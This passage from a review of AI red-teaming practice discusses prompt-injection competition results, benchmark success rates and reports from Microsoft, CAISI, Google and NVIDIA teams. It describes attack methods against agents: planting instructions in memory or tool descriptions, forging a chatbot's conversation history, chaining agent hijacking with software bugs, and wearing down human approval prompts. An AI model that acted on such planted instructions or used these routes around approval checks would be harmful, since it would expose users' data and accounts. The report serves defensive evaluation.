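For every model, total successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The line would have flattened if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, and become steeper if they had been steadily learning how to beat each model.

Dziemian and colleagues did not test the cause, but several features of the competition would help to keep the number of successes rising at a steady rate. A participant who found a working attack could reuse it in another scenario or on another model, and each success counted separately. The organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so a version with one word changed also counted. They also released new scenarios in waves. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, and they could apply what they learned on one target to the next.

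Between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, the line did become steeper for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. The lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered templates that worked widely.

The steady line therefore doesn't mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses at the same rate. Most of the 8,648 successes could be variations on a much smaller number of ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives a similar warning about red teams in general, and reports that training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack. Organisers could make their totals more useful by also counting distinct families of attack.

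The line shows that repeated attempts continued to produce successes. At a success rate of 0.5%, participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5, which is laborious by hand but easy to script. This is an average across 37 scenarios, 24 of which produced no successes against that model.

### Later rounds and current models

The Arena has become a regular event. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first model with downloadable weights, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as data theft, data destruction and unintended payments.

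Developers also use attacks from the competitions as benchmarks and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic's current benchmark covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. It replaced Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

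The table compares the published figures for three Claude models. The figures for the older benchmark come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All attempts in the 2025 Arena | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Successful Arena attacks, replayed | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% with 1 attempt, 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
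| Claude Opus 4.8 | Current benchmark | 0.5% with 1 attempt, 5.5% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Current benchmark | 0.2% with 1 attempt, 2.0% with 15 |

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeed anywhere from 0.5% to 63% of the time, depending on the attacks and the number of tries. The Arena figure includes every attempt, even weak early ones, while the benchmarks start with attacks that have already proved strong. The benchmark changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% does not show a 24-fold improvement. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 is a fairer comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the current benchmark.

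However, the benchmark replays recorded attacks, and Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that beat their models in the Arena to help them build defences. A lower score on a later benchmark may therefore reflect resistance to familiar attacks more than to new ones. For example, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.5% per attempt on the benchmark but 7.03% against the adaptive attacker in the coding test, though the tasks also differed.

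Reflection AI tested 11 models with one fixed attack on a modified version of AgentDojo, and recorded no successes in 949 trials against either Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But both were among the models that held out against the adaptive agents of Kurakin and colleagues in only 1% of scenarios, though those scenarios asked only for harmless actions.

Reflection AI also commissioned a test of its model, Beam, using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had up to 200 attempts in each of 85 prompt-injection scenarios. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade found a successful attack in most scenarios. Such results are hard to credit to automation alone, because Shade's training includes techniques that human competitors used in the Arena.

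In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Participants attack agents in simulated environments. The rules require a person to stay in charge of each agent under test, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent faces a ban.

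Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the public Arena now uses only models with their guardrails in place. If those guardrails include the outside filters that the organisers switched off in 2025, attack success rates in the new competition will be closer to those for real products. In that case, a fall from the 2025 rates would not by itself show that the models had improved.

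The attackers are changing too. The best performer in the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more people. A lower success rate in a future round could mean that models have become more resistant or that fewer skilled people took part. Organisers could help distinguish these explanations by including an older model in each round. If attacks on that model also succeeded less often, that would suggest the attackers were weaker.

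## Reports from working red teams

The Arena gave its participants a fixed entry point and a stated goal. A red team working on a real product has to choose its own targets and get permission to attack them. It then has to persuade the product's owner to act on the findings, and check that the repairs work.

### An assessment in eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides an assessment into planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, while the draft was still open for comment, so some details may have changed.

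People do most of the planning. The testers and the owner agree on objectives, assemble a team with the right skills and write rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack and how. The email assistant's developer can authorise attacks on its own service but not on the mail provider's servers, so the team needs the provider's consent or a test copy of the product. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the rules for Google's AI red team, which may attack only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages. Its members may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they attack synthetic accounts so that they never touch real customer data. They also keep a detailed log, which helps Google's defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, both sides use the log to see what the defenders missed. Software can create the test accounts and record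 most of the log.

Reconnaissance means gathering information about the system's design, behaviour and defences. NeuralTrust gives the example of inferring which family of models a product uses from how it refuses unsafe requests. Tools can send the many questions this takes and compare the answers, and ordinary network scanners can list servers and software versions. People have to judge which answers are accurate, because the details a model gives about itself may be false. Still, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on 12 months of tests of deployed agents, reports that many of the most damaging attacks depended on details the agent had disclosed, often in reply to a direct question.

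Next the team maps the attack surface, which is every point where someone could reach or influence the system. The map resembles a threat model, but the testers base it on what they have observed, which may differ from the developer's diagram. Tools can list the assistant's components and permissions, but a person may be more likely to realise that calendar invitations also end up in the model's input. The team then compares the map with catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and turns it into a test plan.

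Tools help most during exploitation, when the testers carry out their attacks. An automated attacker can send the email assistant thousands of planted messages overnight. People set its goal, review the attacks that worked and try others it was not built to attempt, such as combining a planted message with a bug in the web page that displays the assistant's reply.

In the persistence phase, testers check whether a compromise outlasts the session in which it began and whether the attacker can go on to perform restricted actions. Agents with memory are especially exposed. Microsoft found that a single injection could plant instructions in an agent's memory, which the agent then carried into later sessions. A script can open a new session every day and check whether the assistant still behaves normally, but a person first has to work out where the product stores information between sessions.

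To assess impact, the team works out what data an attacker could obtain and how far the damage could spread, then rates the severity on a consistent scale. A tool can count the messages a compromised assistant could read, but recognising that one draft contract matters more than 10,000 newsletters requires knowledge of the business.

NeuralTrust lists several measures for the report, including the attack success rate, recall (the share of real positives that a detector catches), the false-positive rate and pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts). Software can calculate all of these, but someone has to check the judge's labels first. People also have to write the report for executives, engineers and compliance staff, who need different things from the same findings.

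In the last phase, the developer repairs the flaws and the team pairs each confirmed attack with a rule for detecting it. Successful attacks also become regression tests, which run automatically whenever the developer changes the product. This is a good use of automation, but a regression test is a static attack, so someone who knows how the repair works also has to try new attacks on the repaired assistant.

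### Microsoft's operations

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew their advice on starting with impacts from this work. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%. About three-quarters of the products were therefore not bare models, unlike the systems tested in most of the published experiments.

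Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's internal weights, and sometimes better. Calculated attacks usually target one model, but a product has other components that may be easier to exploit. In one operation, testers combined several hand-written prompt injections to make a system run code that sent out private user data. They didn't need access to the weights for this, but they did need to understand how the system passed a model's output to other software.

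That preference for simple attacks comes from work on older models, and developers have since trained their models to resist many familiar prompts. Attacks on the software around a model are less likely to be outdated.

In one of Microsoft's case studies, the security flaw was outside the model. The team examined an application that used generative AI to process videos and found that it contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for handling video. The old version was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to systems the attacker cannot reach directly. An attacker might have been able to reach internal resources and gain further privileges by uploading a specially made video. The developers updated FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment without network access, so that a similar flaw in future would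 do less harm.

A tester who only sent prompts to this application would almost certainly have missed the flaw. But the case is poor evidence that automated tools in general miss such flaws. Ordinary dependency scanners compare each component's version with a database of known vulnerabilities, so they are designed to detect problems like an outdated copy of FFmpeg. Teams should therefore run conventional scanners on AI products too.

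The team built PyRIT because new products were arriving faster than people could test them by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider human judgement essential, partly because a model grading responses may recognise hate speech but is less reliable on specialised subjects such as medicine or cybersecurity. An expert can tell whether a fluent answer would help someone cause harm.

Cultural knowledge matters for a similar reason. A phrase can be harmless in one country and a serious insult in another, and translating an English test set will not reveal the difference. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Those three all have a great deal of text online, however, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less need further study,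 as do harms that depend on local politics and culture.

Microsoft's team repairs models through what it calls break-fix cycles. Testers attack the model, developers change its training or defences, and the testers attack again. The team did this with the Phi-3 models. Repeating the cycle matters because a repair can create a new weakness, and the first round may remove only the weaknesses that were easiest to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, and don't expect the process to reach perfect security.

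### What Microsoft's team has changed since

Agents now take up more of the team's attention. In April 2025, Microsoft published a list of the ways agents can fail, based largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. In June 2026, after the 12 months of tests, Microsoft added seven categories:

- compromise of an agent's supply chain, for example through tool descriptions that contain hostile instructions
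- goal hijacking, which redirects the agent while it appears to be doing its assigned task
- one agent gaining privileges by misleading another about its identity or permissions
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a session, in which material introduced early biases later steps
- abuse of plugins and the Model Context Protocol
- disclosure of the system's capabilities or architecture

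The testers most consistently exploited weaknesses in human approval. They wore people down with repeated requests for consent, took advantage of agents that did not always ask for it, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several engagements, an attack that started with outside content succeeded with no human action beyond starting the agent.

The team behind the email assistant can use these findings to decide what to test. If the assistant decides when to request approval, an attacker may be able to make it skip that step. Microsoft recommends that the approval step run every time, regardless of what the model decides. The approval prompt should describe the tool's actual action, because a compromised agent may describe it misleadingly. A tester can check both in the surrounding software, then test with real people to see whether they read the prompt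 or just click through it.

Microsoft also decided that its staff could not supply all the expertise it needed. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced the company's External Red Team Alliance in July. Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a separate network of specialists who can join its tests when a subject, language or type of attack requires them.

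The gifts support independent research, do not pay for tests of particular products, and seem fairly small. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount. If all 18 labs received this much, the total was $450,000. The specialist network is more likely to affect Microsoft's own assessments, but the announcement includes no results from it yet, so it is too early to say whether outsiders find flaws that the staff would have missed.

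Under a separate agreement, Microsoft is working with CAISI on shared datasets, frameworks and workflows for adversarial assessment, according to the company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). This could make the team's results easier to compare with other people's.

### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

An earlier CAISI test, in July 2025, showed how unusual expertise can help a tester. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer and can use websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI's specialists in cybersecurity and agent security understand the architecture, and that CAISI later attacked the released product.

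The specialists found two new software flaws. At first they thought the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit, but they then found they could bypass those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. The complete attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could use in that session, and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

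CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws useless. OpenAI's own account, the better source on this point, says that CAISI did. Either way, people who knew about the flaws initially underestimated them.

Testing either part alone would have led to the same mistake. A conventional penetration tester might have reported two bugs behind a solid barrier and given them a low priority. A specialist in prompt injection might have measured how often planted text could redirect the agent, and assumed that the product's protections would limit the damage. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is

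P(hijack) × P(exploit, given a hijack).

Testing the software without hijacking the agent measures the probability of exploiting the flaws from outside, which in this case looked close to zero. In CAISI's attack, the probability of hijacking the agent multiplied by the probability that the flaws then worked was about 0.5. Neither probability can exceed 1, so each must have been at least about 0.5. The flaws that had seemed unexploitable therefore worked at least about half the time once CAISI had hijacked the agent.

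The hijacked agent probably helped because it was already behind the protections that kept outsiders away from the flawed software. The email assistant is in a similar position. A bug in an internal service might look harmless because no outsider can reach it, but the assistant may be able to reach the service while reading an outsider's message. When ranking bugs in such a service, the team should assume an attacker may control the assistant.

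CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. The account omits which steps the agent performed, so readers cannot tell from it how much the people or the agent could have done alone.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. Such a fast repair was probably possible because the flaws were bugs in ordinary software. Fixing them would stop a hijacked agent from exploiting them, but the agent would still be susceptible to hijacking. OpenAI does not report the result of a retest, so it is unclear how completely the fixes worked.

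### Repairing and testing again

From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI to test the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for many different harmful requests. Over many rounds, it attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them, and the two met about once a week.

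The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained the classifiers that look for dangerous content. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it revealed configuration errors that let malicious material enter or leave the system unchecked by the moderation software. Testing the classifier alone would not have found these errors.

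The testers had access that a criminal would not get. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, use versions of the main model without some of its guardrails, and switch off individual protections to examine the others. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Such access lets testers find more weaknesses in a given time, but as in the Arena, their success rate does not estimate an outsider's. A team can address this by developing an attack with full access and then repeating it with the protections switched on.

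OpenAI says that by the end, the institute considered the safeguards much stronger. Universal jailbreaks that evaded the whole moderation system now required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded. This is better evidence than a list of completed repairs because it describes what happened when skilled people attacked the repaired system. It would be stronger if it included how many hours or attempts a jailbreak took before and after the repairs.

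Sometimes a system needs to be redesigned rather than repaired one flaw at a time. The same two government institutes tested Anthropic's systems, and CyberScoop reports that one universal jailbreak was so serious that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture. After a change like that, the old regression tests could still check for known attacks, but testers would also have to map the new design from scratch.

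### Google's and NVIDIA's accounts

Google's AI red team agrees with Microsoft's about where to look for security problems. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that the vast majority of AI-related security problems appear only after a developer puts a model into a product and lets it act. They have found that attacking a model is more like deceiving a person than exploiting a conventional bug. The AI specialists still often work with Google's traditional red team, which may have to break into an internal system before the specialists can reach a training pipeline or a model.

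*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, of a banking chatbot that had not yet gone into service. The testers found an exposed interface with a SQL injection flaw, which gave them control of the database server. The chatbot also accepted its conversation history from the user's side without checking it for tampering. By adding false instructions to the history, the testers got the model to ignore its original instructions and made unauthorised changes to accounts.

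Much of the remedy for the second weakness lies outside the model, although the weakness looks like a model failure. Daniels and Muneer recommend that the application cryptographically sign the conversation history, so that it can detect any change, and reject privileged instructions that come from a user. A web security scanner might have found the SQL injection flaw, but a tester needed some knowledge of how language models use a conversation to recognise that the model would trust a forged history.

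NVIDIA's AI red team published two sets of findings, nine months apart. In October 2025, after assessing dozens of applications over several years, the team named three problems as the most significant. Some applications ran model-written code without isolating it properly. Others had faulty permissions on their retrieval stores, so users could read documents they should not see, or attackers could add their own. Some also displayed links or images from a model's output in a way that could send private data to an outside server.

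NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, covers six months of tests on agents. Those that the team managed to exploit typically shared four faults:

- People who had no need for the agent could use it.
- The agent's tools allowed it to run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and other secrets in plain text.

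The two lists overlap considerably, even though the products had changed. In both, the surrounding software lets a model run code or send data out. NVIDIA's testers often persuaded agents to cooperate by presenting a harmful request as legitimate work. Defences that relied on instructions to the model, or on a second model as a judge, regularly failed. NVIDIA says that newer models are harder to manipulate, but that its testers could still subvert nearly all of them with enough time and expertise.

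These reports also contain a rough comparison between protected and unprotected agents. Testers found agents that answered only authorised users much harder to attack. Where the owner restricted outgoing connections, testers had to work entirely through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable, but some testers still got secrets out through the chat. Limiting the email assistant's network connections would therefore reduce the risk without removing it, and the assistant should not be able to read its own mailbox credential.

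NVIDIA and Google organise their red teams similarly. NVIDIA divides an assessment into reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse. It prefers to put security testers, machine-learning researchers and responsible-AI specialists on the same team or on neighbouring ones, although each group could take the part that matches its expertise. The CAISI test supports this arrangement, because separate teams might each have found a piece of that attack and filed it as a minor problem.

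Google is also trying to hand more of the work to AI agents. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026) proposes automating one part of a manual exercise at a time, such as reconnaissance, and later connecting the parts through a coordinating program. Fabian mainly wants to prepare companies for criminals who use agents against them, which is a different task from testing an AI product. The gradual approach would suit both tasks, because people can check each part before they rely on it. NVIDIA still uses manual red teaming when deciding whether to release a model, and values it more for exploration than for repeatable scores.

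### How far to trust the reports

The reports describe real products, with the access controls, old software and awkward connections that laboratory tests usually leave out. They can show that a type of flaw exists and how people found it, but most don't give the numbers needed to estimate how common it is.

| Account | What the team tested | What it reports | What a reader would need to calculate a rate |
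|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, to October 2024 | More than 100 products | Product mix, lessons and selected cases | Number of products with each type of flaw |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Deployed agents, over 12 months | "High" or "very high" frequency | Number of agents tested and number exploited |
| OpenAI on CAISI's test | One product | Two flaws and about 50% success | Number of attempts |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Dozens of applications | Three most significant problems | Number of applications with each problem |
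| NVIDIA, July 2026 | Multiple agents, over six months | Four recurring faults | Number of agents tested and number exploited |
| Daniels and Muneer | One chatbot | A chain of flaws | Results from Mandiant's other tests |

The precision of CAISI's 50% success rate depends on the number of attempts. If it came from five successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100, it would run from about 40% to 60%. Any rate in these ranges would be alarming enough to justify fixing the flaws, but the width of the interval would matter to anyone measuring whether a partial repair had helped.

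NVIDIA's team identified the four faults by looking at the agents it had exploited. Suppose 80% of those agents lacked proper access control, but so did 80% of the agents that resisted attack. The missing control would then not explain why some agents failed and others didn't. The testers' experience with better-protected agents makes such equal rates unlikely here, but a reader can't calculate how much each control reduced the risk.

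Companies also choose what to publish. A test that found nothing is less interesting to write about, so published cases probably make the average product look easier to attack than it is. But companies have good reason to withhold serious flaws they cannot repair, so the worst cases may be missing too. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements but gives no technical details, so the public depends on OpenAI, the maker of the product, for an account of that test.

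The agreement between the teams carries some weight because they examined different products. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Mandiant, whose consultants see many companies' systems, also reports that the most pressing problems are rarely new attacks specific to AI. But the teams read one another's work and recruit people with similar backgrounds. Security professionals may find many familiar software flaws partly because they know how to look for them, and they may miss subtler failures of the model.

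None of the reports compares a scanner, a conventional penetration tester and a mixed team on the same product with equal time. They therefore cannot show how many of the published flaws a scanner or a conventional tester would have found, or how many flaws the red teams missed.

Two teams could at least estimate the second number by testing the same product without sharing notes. Suppose one finds 12 flaws in the email assistant and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 10 may be about half of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four that both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. The true number of missed flaws would probably be higher, because flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, which inflates the overlap.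 If one of the "teams" were a scanner, the comparison would also show which flaws only the scanner found and which only the people found.

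## Surveys, interviews and reviews of practice

Surveys and interviews, unlike reports from specialist red teams, also cover organisations that have no such team, and they let testers describe their managers anonymously.

### What practitioners said in 2020 and 2022

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At each, they spoke to the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28.) Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

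Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow had already been tested against adversarial attacks. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle security. A weakness can easily go untested when the customer and the supplier each rely on the other to test for it.

The sample leaned towards large organisations and security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care, and it contained no startups, so the average company was probably no better prepared. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT, and others have since filled some of the gaps the interviews revealed. For example, Siva Kumar and colleagues called for a shared catalogue of attacks modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, and ATLAS now provides one.

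Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They asked whether anyone had ever circumvented the respondent's AI systems, and 24 (17%) said yes. Only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

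Three of the five attacks were evasion, though respondents doubted that two of these were deliberate. The other two were poisoning. In one, employees who labelled training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. A threat model that lists only outside attackers would not cover this case.

These figures are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. Nine people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their field, so the respondents were probably more aware of attacks than their colleagues. Another person declined for confidentiality reasons, and a victim who never noticed an attack would have answered no.

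Respondents' ratings of threats need similar caution. Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack as a check. Respondents rated it lower overall than the real attacks, but some reported high concern about it.

### The access that attackers have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) is a later survey of 271 practitioners. It compares what they said an outsider could see or change in their systems with the assumptions in published attack research.

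Among respondents, 33% let outsiders submit inputs and see the model's outputs, a quarter gave outsiders no access, and 7% accepted outside inputs without showing the outputs. Similarly, a stranger who writes to the email assistant usually cannot see its output.

The table compares the number of queries that respondents' systems allowed with the number that published attacks needed. Model stealing means using queries to build a working copy of a model.

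| Queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Black-box evasion attacks that need this many | Model-stealing attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. The systems tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the attacks needed a number in between. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the attacks impractical, because a system with no limit is open to all of them. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on at least the 24% of systems that allow more than that.

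The mismatch was also large for poisoning. Of 16 studies in an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three altered more. Only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data. Others collected data from public sources, where an attacker might tamper with it before it is collected, but only about one in ten drew between 10% and 30% of their data from such sources.

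This criticism is weaker now that Souly and colleagues have planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, since an attacker may not need a large share of the data. Grosse and colleagues also collected their answers between April and July 2023, and did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence about assistants that a company builds on someone else's language model.

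### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The newer studies used different questions and different respondents, so they can't show whether the proportion of organisations without tools has fallen since 2020. Some also use older data than their publication dates suggest. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference. They report that concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

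If that is right, the people who build models may be the least likely to ask for a security test. But the evidence is very weak. The two results for security had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and those for machine learning had 0.056 and 0.101. With only 12 people, one different answer could move a result across the usual threshold of 0.05.

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. Interviewees said good testing should cover whole conversations, but 19 of the 22 tested only single exchanges. A scanner loaded with their prompts would have the same limitation.

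Most of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted. The researchers also left out work on security exploits, so the interviews are better evidence about how people build tests for harmful content than about how companies look for vulnerabilities.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) covers daily work in companies more closely, through interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Eleven of the testers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Their distrust does not show how many weaknesses the tools miss. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and most of their work concerned harmful content.

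Practitioners seem more positive about tools that help them plan. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners rated three threat-modelling methods and preferred the one with tool support and a catalogue of threats specific to generative AI. They also asked for templates and short training sessions. Their ratings measure how useful they found each method, so a highly rated method could still miss a serious threat.

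All of these studies depend on what people say they do. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (2026) instead examined the public files of 157 open-source agent projects, including their safeguards and tests. Quality checks were common, but they covered some parts of an agent's work much better than others. Project files are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, though a test file does not prove that anyone runs the test or acts on a failure. Commercial products may also differ from these open-source projects.

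### The "security theater" criticism

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet" or "security theater", a show of protection that does little to reduce risk. They examined six publicly reported exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and reviewed 104 research papers.

The six exercises differed in their goals, testers and the time allowed. All found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against releasing the model. Developers published examples of that behaviour in only three cases, and nobody disclosed the full cost. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

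Feffer and colleagues make a narrower charge of theatre than their title suggests, aiming it at people who present red teaming as an answer to every possible risk. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and report that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence therefore supports using red teaming to find flaws, and counts against treating a completed test as proof of safety.

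*Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes the criticism further, arguing that red teaming suits companies that want to acknowledge public concern and show that they are already acting on it. That may explain why companies advertise their tests, but a test run for public relations can still find serious flaws, so what happened to the findings matters more than the motive.

The 2024 review is partly out of date on that point because it relies on early exercises that the developers chose to disclose. OpenAI's later account of its work with the UK AI Security Institute, for example, gives much more information about repairs, but not enough for outsiders to measure the improvement.

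### How organisations miss weaknesses

Tests miss some weaknesses because nobody has decided what they should cover. Feffer and colleagues found that broad instructions to look for harmful behaviour did not always lead to a broad search. Crowdworkers with limited time returned to the kinds of failure that were easiest to produce, and harder ones could go untested.

A scope can also be precise but far too narrow. Ren and colleagues interviewed one tester who checked a social media company's comment-writing bot against a list of keywords, and another who tested a government chatbot with a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. With such lists, these human testers could do little more than a scanner.

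Disagreement about severity makes it hard to decide what to repair. In ordinary software, a known flaw usually gets a public identifier and a severity score out of ten. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed the lack of an equivalent for machine learning as a gap. Some AI flaws, such as EchoLeak, now fit the system used for ordinary software, but many findings do not. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private data.

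The attack success rate doesn't fill this gap, because it counts successful attacks but doesn't measure the damage they do. Srivastava and colleagues add that the rate means little if the test prompts don't suit the product. For a banking chatbot, they propose one rate for prompts about banking and another for unrelated prompts. Separate rates would make reports clearer, but a team would still have to decide whether one leaked account number matters more than 50 rude replies.

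Their review of automated red teaming is of limited help in understanding how companies work. The papers it collected often discussed standard image datasets, such as handwritten digits, and seldom mentioned the benchmarks that red teams use. It does cite a Chinese-language benchmark that exposed weaknesses English-centred tests had missed. A company that buys an English-language scanner for a product sold in China could therefore get a reassuring report only because the scanner missed weaknesses that a Chinese-language test would expose.

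Keeping AI and security teams separate leaves another kind of gap, and Sinha and colleagues suggest practices each could adopt from the other. AI teams could adopt written rules of engagement, profiles of real attackers and agreed disclosure procedures. Security teams could learn to test behaviour that varies from run to run, and to consult psychologists or virologists about harms outside their expertise. Sinha and colleagues report no trial in which merged teams found more flaws, but CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is a good example in favour of merging them.

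Finally, a test can find a weakness that nobody then fixes. Eleven participants in Ren and colleagues' study said testing began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. At that stage a serious finding threatens the launch date. One tester said the team had attacked weather-forecasting software and been able to pause the sensors feeding the AI system. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design, and managers ordered the testers to stop. This is one person's account, and the managers may have seen it differently.

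Testers may also lack the standing to insist on changes. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Feffer and colleagues describe a related problem: internal teams may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while outside teams that would recommend it usually have no power to do so. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* points to "violet teaming", which combines finding risks with working on solutions. Ren and colleagues favour testing throughout development, when the design is easier to change.

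Findings can also fail to reach other affected companies. Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let people extract a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the tester and the owner agree in advance who will inform other affected developers.

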